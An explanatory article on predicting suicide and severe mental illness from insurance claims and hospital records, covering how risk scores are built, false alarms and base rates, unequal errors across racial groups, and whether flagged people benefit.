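# Predicting mental illness from insurance and hospital records: consent, privacy, stigma and discrimination

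## How insurance and hospital records become psychiatric risk scores

Psychiatric risk prediction estimates how likely a person is to develop a mental disorder, or to attempt suicide, within a set period. Over roughly the past decade, health systems, insurers and university groups have built computer models that make this estimate from existing records. Some models use the bills that doctors and pharmacies send to insurers, some use hospital and clinic records, and many use both. An organisation may then act on the result, for instance by having a nurse phone the people who score highest, most of whom never asked for a score.

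The case for predicting mental illness from health records rests largely on missed chances to identify people earlier. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) cites a large study across eight American health systems, in which more than 83% of the people who died by suicide had made a health care visit in the year before their death. *Development and validation of a machine learning model to identify individuals* (Marafino, Kline-Simon and colleagues, 2026) notes that psychotic disorders, which involve hallucinations, delusions or badly disordered thinking, often go unrecognised for years after symptoms begin, and that longer delays before treatment are associated with worse outcomes. If the records hold early signs, a model might find some of these people sooner than a clinician would.

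### Two kinds of record

Claims data are the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to an insurer. Each claim gives little more than the patient, date and provider, with codes for the diagnosis, procedure or drug. Claims are especially useful because an insurer receives them from providers who have no connection with one another. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cautions researchers in *Real-World Data* (2024) that claims exist to support payment and may not accurately reflect a patient's illness. *Big data for bipolar disorder* (2016), a review of data sources in psychiatry, notes that claims lack test results and can arrive months late, and that billing rules can influence which diagnosis a provider enters. About 17% of commercially insured Americans also changed coverage each year, which interrupts the history any one insurer holds.

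Hospitals and clinics keep electronic health records mainly to treat patients, but also use them for billing and quality audits. The records contain codes, test results and clinicians' notes in ordinary language. They lack information about care received elsewhere, and the mental health information they do contain is incomplete. *Impact of Electronic Health Records on Information Practices in Mental Health Contexts* (2022), a review, describes one study in which a search of diagnostic codes alone would have missed 110 of 119 mental health diagnoses, although other parts of the record contained evidence for them. Another study in the review compared health records with insurance claims and found many psychiatric services missing from the health records. The first study's sample is small, but its result suggests why some researchers want the notes as well as the codes.

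Both kinds of record are incomplete. The FDA notes that patients with mental health conditions sometimes pay a private clinic themselves, which may leave no insurance claim, and that records are created only when a person has contact with the health system. A model therefore has little data on someone who avoids doctors, and a low score for that person may reflect missing records rather than low risk.

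### From a visit to a flag

Nora, an invented patient, is 17. In March she tells her family doctor that she cannot sleep. The doctor diagnoses insomnia and bills the insurer under the code G47.00. In April the doctor prescribes an antidepressant, and the pharmacy's claim lists the drug, the dose and the number of days supplied. In May Nora goes to an emergency department with a racing heart. The staff find nothing wrong with her heart and record a panic attack. Their notes also mention that an uncle has bipolar disorder and that she has stopped seeing her friends. The notes stay in the hospital's file, while the insurer receives a date, a price and some codes. Nora also sees a counsellor, whom her mother pays in cash and who appears in neither record.

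The next step turns the codes into inputs for a model. One well-documented method comes from *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, a 2018 paper by the Mental Health Research Network, a consortium of research groups inside American health systems. The researchers reduced each patient's history to yes-or-no questions. For a category of diagnosis, they asked whether a clinician had recorded it in the past 90 days, the past year and the past five years. They asked similar questions about medications and emergency visits, and added age, sex, race, type of insurance, neighbourhood income and answers to a depression questionnaire. Combinations of these brought the total to 313 candidate inputs.

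Researchers set the weight of each input using past patients whose outcomes they already know. The network assembled records of nearly 20 million visits by about three million people between 2009 and 2015, and checked whether a suicide attempt or suicide death followed each visit within 90 days. It found 24,133 attempts and 1,240 deaths. The researchers then applied a statistical procedure called LASSO to 65% of the visits to find the weights that best separated visits followed by an attempt from the rest. LASSO removes inputs that add little by setting their weights to zero, which left about a hundred inputs in each of the models for attempts. The researchers tested the finished models on the remaining 35% of visits, because a model can fit chance patterns in its training data and then predict poorly for new patients.

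Suppose a much simpler model, also invented, starts every patient at −6.0. It adds 0.3 for a diagnosis of insomnia in the past year, 0.8 for an antidepressant in the past 90 days and 1.2 for an emergency visit for mental health in the past 90 days. Nora has all three entries, so her total is −3.7. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^3.7), converts this total into a risk score between 0 and 1, which is about 0.024 for Nora. A patient with none of the three entries would score about 0.0025. Nora's score is nearly ten times as high, but if the model is accurate, about 976 of every 1,000 patients with her score would not attempt suicide in the period.

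The flag depends on a threshold that people choose. Nora is flagged at a threshold of 0.02 but not at 0.03. The choice depends partly on staffing. *Predicting and Preventing Suicide at Entry to Mental Health Care* (Hsin, Papini and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with about 4.6 million members, put a suicide model into practice. Managers there set the threshold by weighing the expected workload against a review of the cases that a change would newly flag. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) instead flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each facility, so the same score could lead to a flag at one hospital but not at another.

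*Sensitivity* is the share the model flags among people who will have the outcome, and *specificity* is the share it leaves unflagged among those who will not. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. It is the measure most directly relevant to someone who is flagged, and it depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how common the outcome is in the group being screened.

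Models that read clinicians' notes work the same way but use far more inputs. Marafino and colleagues tried to predict which of 406,268 Kaiser members aged 15 to 29 who had visited primary care would receive a first diagnosis of a psychotic disorder within 12 months. They broke two years of notes into single words and pairs of words, which gave more than three million inputs, and added six structured items such as age, sex and clinic department. When comparing a visit that was followed by a diagnosis with one that wasn't, the full model gave the first a higher risk score about 83% of the time, compared with 61% for a version that used only the six structured items. Influential words included "psychiatrist", "anxiety" and "thc", a reference to cannabis.

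All of these models predict an entry in a record. The psychosis model was trained to predict whether a clinician would enter a diagnostic code, not whether a person would fall ill. A young person who became psychotic but saw no clinician would be labelled in the training data as having stayed well. The suicide models have a similar problem because they count injuries and poisonings of undetermined intent as probable suicide attempts. The network's researchers defend that choice with checks of the underlying charts and of later coding. The choice seems reasonable, but any errors that remain are built into the models.

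### Training, scoring, flagging, outreach

Nora's story runs together four acts that an organisation can perform separately. A person might reasonably accept one and object to another.

Training a model uses records in bulk. The network's researchers worked with de-identified data, from which names and other direct identifiers had been removed, and ethics boards at each health system approved the research. Nobody needs to contact a patient at this stage, and the VA contacted no veterans for its own modelling, according to *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides by McCarthy, a VA official. Training is a secondary use of records, meaning a use for a purpose other than the care or payment for which they were made.

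Scoring applies the finished model to an identifiable person. It produces inferred data, which is information the person never disclosed and may not know. Everyone in the group is scored, including the great majority who are never flagged. In a little over five months from October 2023, the Northern California model calculated scores for 56,124 intake visits (first appointments for mental health care) by 48,676 patients.

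A score can go unread until the next one replaces it, but recording a flag shows the result to other people and may make it last. At the VA, coordinators open a dashboard that lists the flagged veterans at their hospital and notify each veteran's clinician. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) reports that coordinators and clinicians must both document their engagement with the veteran in the health record. For someone in Nora's position, it then matters who can open the file and how long the entry stays there.

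Of the four acts, outreach is the first that the person is sure to notice. The VA's director of suicide prevention told Government Executive that the calls follow no script, but that the veteran will hear something like "identified as being at elevated risk for suicide", followed by an offer of help. In Northern California, the flag instead prompts the clinician to assess suicide risk at an appointment the patient has already booked, so the patient hears the news there rather than from a caller who already has a view of their state of mind. Staff telephone only if the patient misses the appointment.

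### Screening, diagnosis and clinical prediction

A diagnosis is a clinician's judgment, after examining someone, that the person has a disorder now. A risk score is an estimate about the future that a computer can calculate without anyone meeting the person. Population screening calculates these scores for everyone in a broad group, whatever their reason for seeing a doctor. The psychosis study did this with past records, and included young people whether or not they had reported psychiatric symptoms.

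In questionnaire screening, by contrast, the patient supplies the answers. Primary care clinicians in the United States screen for depression at most visits, often with a question about suicide, according to the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), in *Primary care can play key role in suicide prevention*. They usually use the PHQ-9, whose ninth item asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Patients can see what the clinic is asking, and they can skip the question or answer it falsely. Many patients who die by suicide do not report such thoughts beforehand. In McCarthy's figures, 72% of suicides were among VA patients who had screened negative on that item.

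Record-based scores appeal to health systems partly because they don't depend on patients' answers to a questionnaire. In the trial that Stumbo and colleagues designed, clinicians do a fuller risk assessment of flagged patients, even those who missed the questionnaire, refused it or denied having suicidal thoughts. The researchers stress that the flag prompts an assessment and leaves treatment to the clinician's judgment. However, it gives patients less control, since they could previously avoid further assessment by saying no.

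Some models make predictions only about people already in psychiatric care. A Danish group used records from psychiatric clinics to predict which patients would progress to schizophrenia or bipolar disorder within five years, and a London group refined a psychosis risk calculator for users of mental health services by adding terms from their notes, such as disturbed sleep and paranoia. These patients know that clinicians are assessing their mental health, and the outcome is far more common among them. By contrast, in the Kaiser psychosis study, only 0.19% of primary care visits were followed by a diagnosis within a year. Marafino and colleagues conclude from their results that future work should move away from screening whole populations and towards such higher-risk groups, where a model could serve as a second step after some other sign of trouble.

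### Who runs these systems, and what is in use

Since April 2017, the VA's REACH VET program has used a model to score VA patients each month for risk of suicide. Researchers started with 381 variables and cut them to 61 before the model went into service. By late 2025 the program had flagged more than 130,000 veterans, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Version 2.0 replaced the original model in June 2025, adding military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors and dropping race and ethnicity. Its developers used 650 predictors and data on more than seven million veterans, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reports that the VA's AI inventory, published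 at the end of January 2026, lists REACH VET as still in use.

Integrated health systems, which both insure and treat their members, are well placed to build these models because they hold claims and health records together. Kaiser Permanente is the most active in the published literature. Besides the Northern California program, its Washington region already treats prediction models as part of routine suicide prevention, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Linking financial and public records with health care data* (2024). In October 2025 that region launched a pilot that extends scoring to adults in general primary care. The enrolment target is 500,000, according to the trial registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2025). The pilot will compare how often staff identify a patient at risk and write a safety plan, before and after the launch. The Stumbo trial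 covers behavioural health clinics at Kaiser's Northwest region, Henry Ford Health in Michigan and HealthPartners in Minnesota. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (2026) names the Mayo Clinic as another system that has turned to machine learning for suicide risk.

Insurers run such programs too. The health plan at HealthPartners has used the network's suicide model since 2019 to alert case managers, who phone members and ask them a structured set of questions about suicidal thoughts. Erin Erickson, in an article on the company's site, reports that the program focused on members who already had behavioural health concerns and produced 500 alerts in the year to August 2020. Carelon, a subsidiary of the insurer Elevance, has a claims-based program for children and adolescents at risk of suicide. It also manages behavioural care in Connecticut for more than 800,000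 people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Carelon's *Shifting behavioral health upstream with predictive analytics* describes a model there that predicts which young people will drop out of treatment. Both companies' accounts are promotional. Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI systems, but that requirement does not apply to private insurers, so outsiders know much less about what insurers score and why.

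University groups have mostly produced research models. One team trained models for bipolar disorder on the records of 3.5 million patients at three American health systems, Vanderbilt, Geisinger and Mass General Brigham. The team used only demographic details, diagnostic codes and medications, to make the models easier for other hospitals to adopt. The models still did best where the team had trained them and needed retraining elsewhere. The lead author, Colin Walsh, hoped that they might one day guide screening but told Vanderbilt University Medical Center that "we aren't there yet".

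The great majority of systems documented as in routine use in 2026 predict suicidal behaviour among patients whom a health service or insurer already covers. Models that predict a first diagnosis of schizophrenia, another psychotic disorder or bipolar disorder are still at the research stage. Evidence about one kind of model does not automatically apply to the other, because a warning about the next 90 days and a forecast of a lifelong illness require very different responses from the person who receives them.

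The inputs may also come to include non-medical data. Researchers at Kaiser Permanente Washington have asked members about adding bankruptcies, foreclosures, divorces and arrests, drawn from credit and public records. The Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute reports that about 65% of respondents were willing to have such data linked to their health records, but only 743 of the 7,720 people invited responded.

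## What a flag means: false alarms, missed cases and unequal errors

Services that look for early psychosis have mostly relied on interviews, which reach only the people someone is already worried about. In *Construction of extra-large scale screening tools for risks of severe mental illnesses*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested whether existing records could be used as a first screen of everybody else for risk of severe mental illness, which they defined as schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder, other psychotic disorders and bipolar disorder. They used claims from Aetna, a private American insurer, covering more than 77 million members between 2008 and 2019, and the records of about 2.5 million patients at eight hospitals in Massachusetts.

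### The Aetna study

The researchers started with people whose outcomes they already knew. They counted anyone with at least one diagnostic code for a severe mental illness as a case, and used the date of the first code as the onset. For each case they chose up to ten controls, who had no such code but had the same age, gender and number of earlier diagnoses. Matching on the number of diagnoses ensured that the model's accuracy did not come merely from future patients seeing doctors more often. There were 301,221 cases and 2,439,890 controls in the insurance claims, and 59,319 cases and 297,993 controls in the hospital records.

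The model was a neural network that used only year of birth, gender, and the diagnoses and medications recorded during a 12-month observation window. Each case's window ended between two weeks and a year before the first code. The researchers varied this gap at random so that the model would learn from people at different times before a diagnosis. They trained it on 60% of the people, used 10% to adjust its settings and kept 30% for the final test.

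On the claims data, the model had a sensitivity of 61.9%, a specificity of 79.1% and an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who will have the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who will not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Results were better on the hospital records, with a sensitivity of 66.4%, a specificity of 85.1% and an AUC of 0.83.

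For comparison, the researchers tried a rule that needs no machine learning and flags anyone who already has a code for some other psychological condition. The panic attack in Nora's file would probably be enough. In the insurance claims, the rule caught 40.8% of cases at a specificity of 80.4%. The network did better, catching about 50% more cases with only slightly more false alarms.

The claims model also worked on the hospital records, with an AUC of 0.75, but the AUC of the model trained on hospital records fell to 0.64 on claims. An insurer that adopted a hospital's model would get a much weaker tool than the one the hospital had tested.

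### From a matched sample to 10,000 18-year-olds

Future cases made up 10.9% of the matched claims sample, which helps with training, but no insurer has such a high share of cases among its members. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic test on 18-year-olds, using data from the year before each person's 18th birthday to predict a diagnosis in the year after it. In the claims data, 0.67% of this group received a diagnosis. After further training on people of this age, the model had an AUC of 0.71, a sensitivity of 57.0% and a specificity of 80.1%.

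If an insurer applied this model to 10,000 members turning 18, about 67 would receive a diagnosis of severe mental illness within the year at the study's base rate. The model would flag 57.0% of those 67, about 38 people, and miss 29. It would also flag 19.9% of the other 9,933, about 1,977 people. Of the 2,015 people flagged, 38 would be diagnosed, so the positive predictive value is 1.9%, or about one in 53.

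The same calculation for the matched sample gives a very different answer:

| Per 10,000 people | 18-year-olds | Matched sample |
|---|---|---|
| Will receive a diagnosis | 67 | 1,090 |
| Flagged, and will receive a diagnosis | 38 | 675 |
| Missed | 29 | 415 |
| Flagged, but will not receive a diagnosis | 1,977 | 1,862 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.9% | 27% |

The number of false alarms is almost the same in both columns, but the matched sample contains 16 times as many future cases, so a much larger share of its flags are correct. The model's slightly lower accuracy among the 18-year-olds explains little of this difference. With the sensitivity and specificity it had for them, its positive predictive value would be about 26% in a group where 10.9% were future cases.

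The likelihood ratio expresses this more generally. It is the sensitivity divided by the share of unaffected people whom the model flags, which for the 18-year-olds is 57.0 / 19.9, or about 2.9. Multiplying the odds of the outcome before a flag by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a flag from this model roughly triples the odds, but the risk remains small. A flagged 18-year-old has a risk of about 19 in 1,000, compared with 7 in 1,000 for the whole group and 4 in 1,000 for those without a flag. The model would need a specificity of about 99.6% at the same sensitivity for half of its flags to be correct.

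The better of the two simple rules that the researchers tried flags anyone with an earlier diagnosis from a list of common conditions, such as depression, anxiety or substance misuse. Among the same 10,000 people, it would find about 30 future cases and raise about 1,917 false alarms. The neural network would find eight more cases but would also raise 60 more false alarms. This gain is real, but modest for a model trained on hundreds of thousands of cases.

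In hospital records, too, most flags were false alarms. Among 18-year-olds at the Massachusetts hospitals, where the base rate was 0.86%, the model had a sensitivity of 37.4% and a specificity of 89.0%. Per 10,000 people, it would find 32 future cases, miss 54 and wrongly flag about 1,091 others, for a positive predictive value of 2.9%.

Liu and colleagues also tested the model on people with substance-related diagnoses, but their account of the claims results is contradictory. They described the model as inferior to both simple rules, but in their table it has higher sensitivity and specificity than either, so those figures can't support a conclusion. They acknowledged that accuracy in their two specific uses was relatively low and that a reliable screening tool would need further work. They still thought large-scale screening was promising, and proposed using the scores to map local hot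 spots of risk.

### Later studies of psychosis and suicide

One improvement Liu and colleagues suggested was adding clinicians' notes. The Kaiser psychosis study did so and reached an AUC of 0.83. Yet Marafino and colleagues found that at the true ratio of 526 non-cases to each case, the positive predictive value stayed below 3% at every specificity they examined, from 70% to 99%.

The researchers then simulated groups in which psychosis was more common. With equal numbers of cases and non-cases, the positive predictive value ranged from 71% to 92%, depending on the threshold. It ranged from 13% to 55% with 16 non-cases per case, and from 3% to 10% with 128. Sensitivity at a given specificity barely changed. A published accuracy figure therefore means little to a flagged person without the base rate of the group in which researchers measured it.

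Flags were more often correct in the Danish study of psychiatric patients that Hansen and colleagues published in 2025. According to Marafino and colleagues' summary, its schizophrenia model had a positive predictive value of 10.8%, a specificity of 96.3% and a sensitivity of 19.4%. Together, these figures imply a base rate of about 2.3%, roughly 12 times the rate in the Kaiser study. The Danish patients were already in psychiatric care, and the prediction window was five years instead of one. Because the threshold was high, the model missed about four out of five future cases.

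The Danish team also built a model for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder combined. Aarhus University's *AI may aid in the timely diagnosis of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder* reports that about 13 of every 100 patients the model labelled high risk would be diagnosed with one of the two disorders within five years, as would about 5 of every 100 labelled low risk. This model was worse at telling patients apart, with an AUC of 0.64 compared with 0.80 for schizophrenia alone. Its flags were right more often only because the two disorders together are more common than schizophrenia alone. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the team, said this level of accuracy is "probably not sufficient" for clinical use, but he hopes more advanced language models will improve it.

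In psychiatric care, a flag may also point to something clinicians already suspect. The ten most influential inputs in the Danish model all came from clinical notes and included words for hearing voices and for admission to a psychiatric hospital. Marafino and colleagues checked for a similar effect by removing words about psychiatric services, such as "psychiatrist". The AUC fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, which was not a statistically significant difference, so their model did not depend mainly on earlier referrals.

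Suicide prediction has a much larger literature. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies with 35 million records and 249,000 suicides or episodes of hospital-treated self-harm. In cohort studies, which track outcomes across a whole group of patients, pooled sensitivity was about 45% and specificity was 93% to 95%, so the algorithms had labelled as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. The positive predictive value was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm, at base rates of 0.7% and 2.1% a year.

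Case-control studies select people with and without the outcome, as Liu and colleagues did. For self-harm, the pooled sensitivity of these studies was 82%, compared with 46% in the cohort studies. Spittal and colleagues warn that the case-control design overstates accuracy. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

They also calculated how an algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the pooled results, would perform in different groups. In the general population, where 0.01% of people die by suicide each year, only 0.1% of its suicide flags would be correct. Among patients discharged from hospital after treatment for self-harm, 17% of flags for suicide and 66% of flags for further self-harm would be correct. These figures would be lower in practice, because clinicians usually need a warning for the next days or weeks, when fewer events occur.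 By the review's figures, for example, the Mental Health Research Network's 2018 model flagged 48% of the visits that preceded a suicide within 90 days, but only 0.3% of its flags were correct.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are too inaccurate to screen patients or to decide who gets treatment. They judge that the algorithms fully meet one of 12 accepted principles for a screening programme and partly meet another. They recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient who has self-harmed and offer all of them aftercare that has been proven to help.

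Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful, although they share much of the criticism. Of the 167 models they reviewed, researchers had tested only 14 on outside data, and every study that developed a model was at high risk of bias. But five models performed well in outside tests. The reviewers also report the argument that mental health services with limited resources must assess risk somehow, and at present rely on clinicians' subjective judgment. If that is so, models should be compared with unaided clinicians, but the reviewers could not make this comparison because they excluded studies of how accurate unaided clinicians are.

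### Choosing between false alarms and missed cases

In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) measured how lowering the threshold for a flag increases false alarms. They used a primary care model from the Mental Health Research Network at an Indian Health Service unit in the American Southwest. To catch 35% of the visits that preceded a suicide attempt within 90 days, clinicians would have to evaluate 50 flagged visits for each correct flag. That number rises to 61 to catch 50% of those visits, 123 to catch 70%, and 189 to catch 90%.

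The data can show how many false alarms and missed cases each threshold produces, but choosing a threshold requires a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Let *B* be the benefit of flagging someone who will have the outcome, and *H* the harm of flagging someone who will not. If a person's risk is *p*, a flag does more good than harm on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. The threshold should therefore be *H* / (*B* + *H*). A threshold of 2% makes sense only if the benefit of one correct flag equals the harm of 49 false alarms, and a threshold of 10% only if it equals the harm of nine.

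Researchers often use a formula to set the threshold, which hides the judgment about how to weigh the two errors but doesn't remove it. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. But among 10,000 18-year-olds, one point of sensitivity represents less than one future case, while one point of specificity represents 99 people without the outcome. Maximising the index for this group therefore treats one missed case as equal to about 148 false alarms. In the matched sample, the ratio is about eight to one. Either ratio might be defensible, but they differ only because the base rates differ.

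Thresholds based on staffing have a similar gap. The VA's 0.1% rule sets how many people coordinators must contact, but does not show whether the next person on the list would have benefited from a call. *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning* (Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem more directly by comparing suicide prediction models on accuracy, fairness and the balance between the consequences of different errors.

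Any threshold stated as a level of risk also depends on calibration, meaning whether about 2% of the people who score 2% go on to have the outcome. In the Kaiser psychosis study, the scores were systematically too low, and several standard corrections did not help much. A manager who set a 2% threshold there would not get the trade-off it appears to offer. The problem may be widespread, since Marafino and colleagues cite a review of 308 psychiatric prediction models in which calibration was reported for only 22%.

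Supporters of prediction reasonably reply that a low positive predictive value can be acceptable when the response is inexpensive and harmless. Spittal and colleagues, despite their overall conclusion, cite a simulation in which contacting and following up flagged patients could be cost-effective under some conditions. If a flag only leads a clinician to ask a few more questions at an appointment the patient has already booked, one conversation that matters may justify 52 unnecessary ones.

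The strength of this reply depends on what the organisation does with the flag. If a nurse spends 20 minutes on each of the 2,015 flagged 18-year-olds, that takes about 670 hours, or nearly 18 hours for each of the 38 future cases, before anyone receives treatment. The call may also do harm if the nurse tells a healthy teenager that they might develop schizophrenia. Even a cheap response has to do the 38 some good, and only trials can establish whether it does.

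A low-burden response to a flag also doesn't help the 29 people the model misses. They are no worse off than before if clinicians treat them as they otherwise would, but they could be if a clinician is reassured by the absence of a flag and asks fewer questions.

Spittal and colleagues prefer to offer care to everyone instead of relying on a score. This is realistic for patients who have come to hospital after self-harm, but much harder to do for 10,000 18-year-olds who have not asked for help. For them, the practical alternative to a score is usually to wait until they or someone close to them notices a problem, so the case for prediction depends on whether a flag is better than waiting.

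### Errors in the diagnoses themselves

The figures for psychosis and bipolar disorder also depend on the accuracy of the diagnostic codes. Liu and colleagues needed only one code to count someone as a case, but a clinician might enter a code while still testing a suspicion, or choose the wrong one. When an outcome is rare, even a few such errors can make up a noticeable share of the recorded cases. If one in 1,000 of the unaffected 18-year-olds received a mistaken code, about ten of the 67 recorded cases per 10,000 people would be errors, or about one in seven. Requiring a second code or a matching prescription would exclude some people with mistaken codes, but also some who were ill and did not return for treatment.

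Other people are ill but have no diagnosis code. In *Local adaptation and validation of a transdiagnostic risk calculator*, Ford, Stone and colleagues (2025) adapted a London psychosis calculator for a mental health service in southeast England. The service held records on 430,746 patients, but only 39,771, about 9%, had any psychiatric diagnosis in the coded fields. Staff had generally filled in those fields only when they admitted a patient to hospital. A model trained on the codes alone would have learned mostly about people ill enough to be admitted.

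Ford and colleagues filled the gap with software that finds diagnoses in clinical notes. The software distinguishes disorders the patient has from those a clinician has ruled out or a relative has. But the calculator counted any mention of a symptom, so a note that a patient showed no paranoia could count as a sign of paranoia. The same kind of mistake could affect Nora, whose file contains the words "bipolar disorder" because of her uncle. The adapted calculator was also less accurate, scoring 0.71 on a measure similar to the AUC, compared with the original's 0.85 in London. Ford and colleagues suggest that differences in recording habits, patients and software may have contributed.

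These errors affect the worked example in both directions. Some of the 38 people counted as correct flags may never have been ill, and some of the 1,977 counted as false alarms may be ill but undiagnosed, or may become ill after the year ends. Under any plausible correction, most flags would still be false alarms. If there were one undiagnosed case for every recorded one, and the model found both equally well, the positive predictive value would rise from 1.9% to just under 4%.

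### Unequal errors between groups

An average can also hide large differences between groups of patients. In 2021 Yates Coley and colleagues tested two suicide models on nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits by 1.4 million patients. Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) reports that the records included 768 suicides within 90 days of a visit. With the threshold set at the 90th percentile of risk, one model flagged 62% of the visits by white patients that preceded a suicide, but only 10% of those by Black patients. The same model's AUC was 0.60 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, not much better than chance, compared with 0.83 for white patients.

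Some of these results are based on small numbers. Only 65 visits by Black patients preceded a suicide, and the researchers used about half of the data for testing, so the true sensitivity for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 23%. But even 23% is far below the figure for white patients, and the other model, which used a different statistical method, had the same weakness.

Coley attributes part of the problem to how researchers build models. Coley told Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2021) that researchers currently aim for the best accuracy across the whole population, so the models work best for white patients, the largest group. Access to care is another likely cause. According to the researchers, models built on health records may be less accurate for patients who have more trouble getting care (Psychiatric News, 2021).

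Patients who can't get an appointment have few records that could raise their scores, however distressed they are. Coley and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this among patients with no recorded race. These patients had the highest suicide rate of any group, at 5.7 per 10,000 visits, but the model flagged only 27.5% of their visits that preceded a suicide.

Later tests have not all given the same result. In Haroz and colleagues' study of Indian Health Service visits, 94% of the patients were American Indian or Alaska Native. The Mental Health Research Network's model had an AUC of 0.81 for suicide attempts and 0.86 for suicide deaths, while a model from Vanderbilt University had an AUC of 0.68 for attempts. The researchers had expected both models to do badly. The health service's existing screening identified none of the deaths. The study covered only 37 deaths, and its models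 and setting differed from Coley's, so it does not overturn the earlier result. It does show that a model can work well for a group that was barely present in its training data.

The network's models performed less well in Massachusetts. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) applied the published models to more than 750,000 visits at UMass Memorial Health and obtained AUCs of only 0.67 in primary care and 0.65 in mental health clinics. Models they trained on local data did much better, but in some tests those models caught none of the suicide attempts by Black patients. The test data contained only one such attempt in primary care and 12 in mental health care, too few to show much about how unequal the models are.

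By contrast, *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients*, a 2026 study of people with post-traumatic stress disorder who received opioids, found similar rates of false alarms and missed cases for Black and white patients. Unequal accuracy is therefore not inevitable, but it is common enough to check for.

In the Kaiser psychosis study, Marafino and colleagues found no significant difference in the model's AUC by race or ethnicity, sex or age. However, Black race was the sixth most influential of the model's more than three million inputs. Both findings can be true because a group's AUC only compares members of that group with one another.

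Suppose, for example, the invented model that gave Nora a total of −3.7 added 0.4 to the total of every Black patient. Black patients would keep the same order among themselves, so the AUC for that group would not change. But a Black patient with Nora's history would have a risk score of 0.036 instead of 0.024. At a threshold of 0.03, that patient would get a flag and a white patient with an identical record would not. The Kaiser ranking measures how strongly race moved the scores but not in which direction, so this example shows a possible effect, not what the Kaiser model did.

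The influence of race also has several possible explanations. Psychosis might be more common among Black patients in this population because of differences in living conditions. Clinicians might also be more likely to diagnose psychosis in a Black patient than in a white patient with the same symptoms. In that case the model would learn the clinicians' habit, and its predictions would appear correct on the usual accuracy test, which relies on diagnoses made in the same way. Removing race from the inputs would not fully solve this, since words in the notes and patterns of care can carry much of the same information.

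Missed cases are easier to find for suicide models because a death appears in official records whether or not the person had good access to care. Coley and colleagues could therefore identify the people the models had missed. If a psychosis model misses someone who never gets a diagnosis, the error does not appear in the records. To check whether the model's flags are fair, a health system would need to compare how many people are flagged, how many cases are missed and how many flags are correct in each group, at the threshold it actually uses. Clinicians would also need to make new assessments of a sample of patients without seeing their scores or earlier diagnoses.

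## Whether being flagged leads to useful help

A correct flag helps a person only if someone responds to it and the response works better than the care the person would have received anyway. The case for searching records therefore assumes that clinicians find serious disorders too late, that earlier care improves outcomes, and that records can reveal people whom clinics miss. Even if all three are true, a program will fail unless outreach can bring those people care they would accept.

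### The case for acting on a warning

Supporters often begin with stories of phone calls to people who were flagged. David Shulkin, who ran the VA's health system and then the whole department around the time REACH VET began, told Government Executive that earlier efforts had been mostly reactive. Staff later told him what veterans had said when they answered the phone, such as "How did you know that this was the worst time of my life?" At HealthPartners, in Erickson's account, a case manager called a flagged member and learned that she was thinking about suicide. They planned a lockbox for her firearms that only someone else could open, and the team connected her with a therapist.

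The moral argument behind these stories is that an insurer that ignores the claims it already holds is still making a decision. If those claims show that a member has a one-in-ten chance of attempting suicide within a year, the insurer would struggle to justify its inaction to the member's family afterwards. Most people would expect a doctor who noticed the same pattern in a chart to ask the patient about it, and it is hard to see why that duty should not apply when a computer finds the pattern.

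This is a serious argument, but a duty to rescue depends on having some way to help. The duty also begins only once an organisation has calculated the score, so it can't be a reason to calculate it.

### Whether earlier care works

Psychosis often goes untreated for years. It is harder to establish that earlier treatment improves outcomes, because people who get treatment early differ in other ways from people who get it late. In the late 1990s, one region of Norway tried to shorten the delay with a public information campaign and teams that assessed people quickly. The median time from the start of psychosis to treatment was five weeks in that region, compared with 16 weeks in areas of Norway and Denmark without a campaign. Hegelstad and colleagues reported in 2012 that 31% of patients from the campaign region had recovered after ten years, compared with 15% from the other areas. The study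 did not assign regions at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

An American trial that Kane and colleagues published in 2016 used random assignment. At 34 clinics, 404 people with a first episode of psychosis received either usual care or a coordinated package of medication, therapy, family education and help with work or study. Quality of life improved more with the package, especially for people who had been ill for less than about 17 months before treatment. Jonas and colleagues cautioned in 2020 that some of the apparent advantage of early treatment may arise because patients who start early are at an earlier stage of the illness. They may look healthier a few years later even if the treatment changed nothing.

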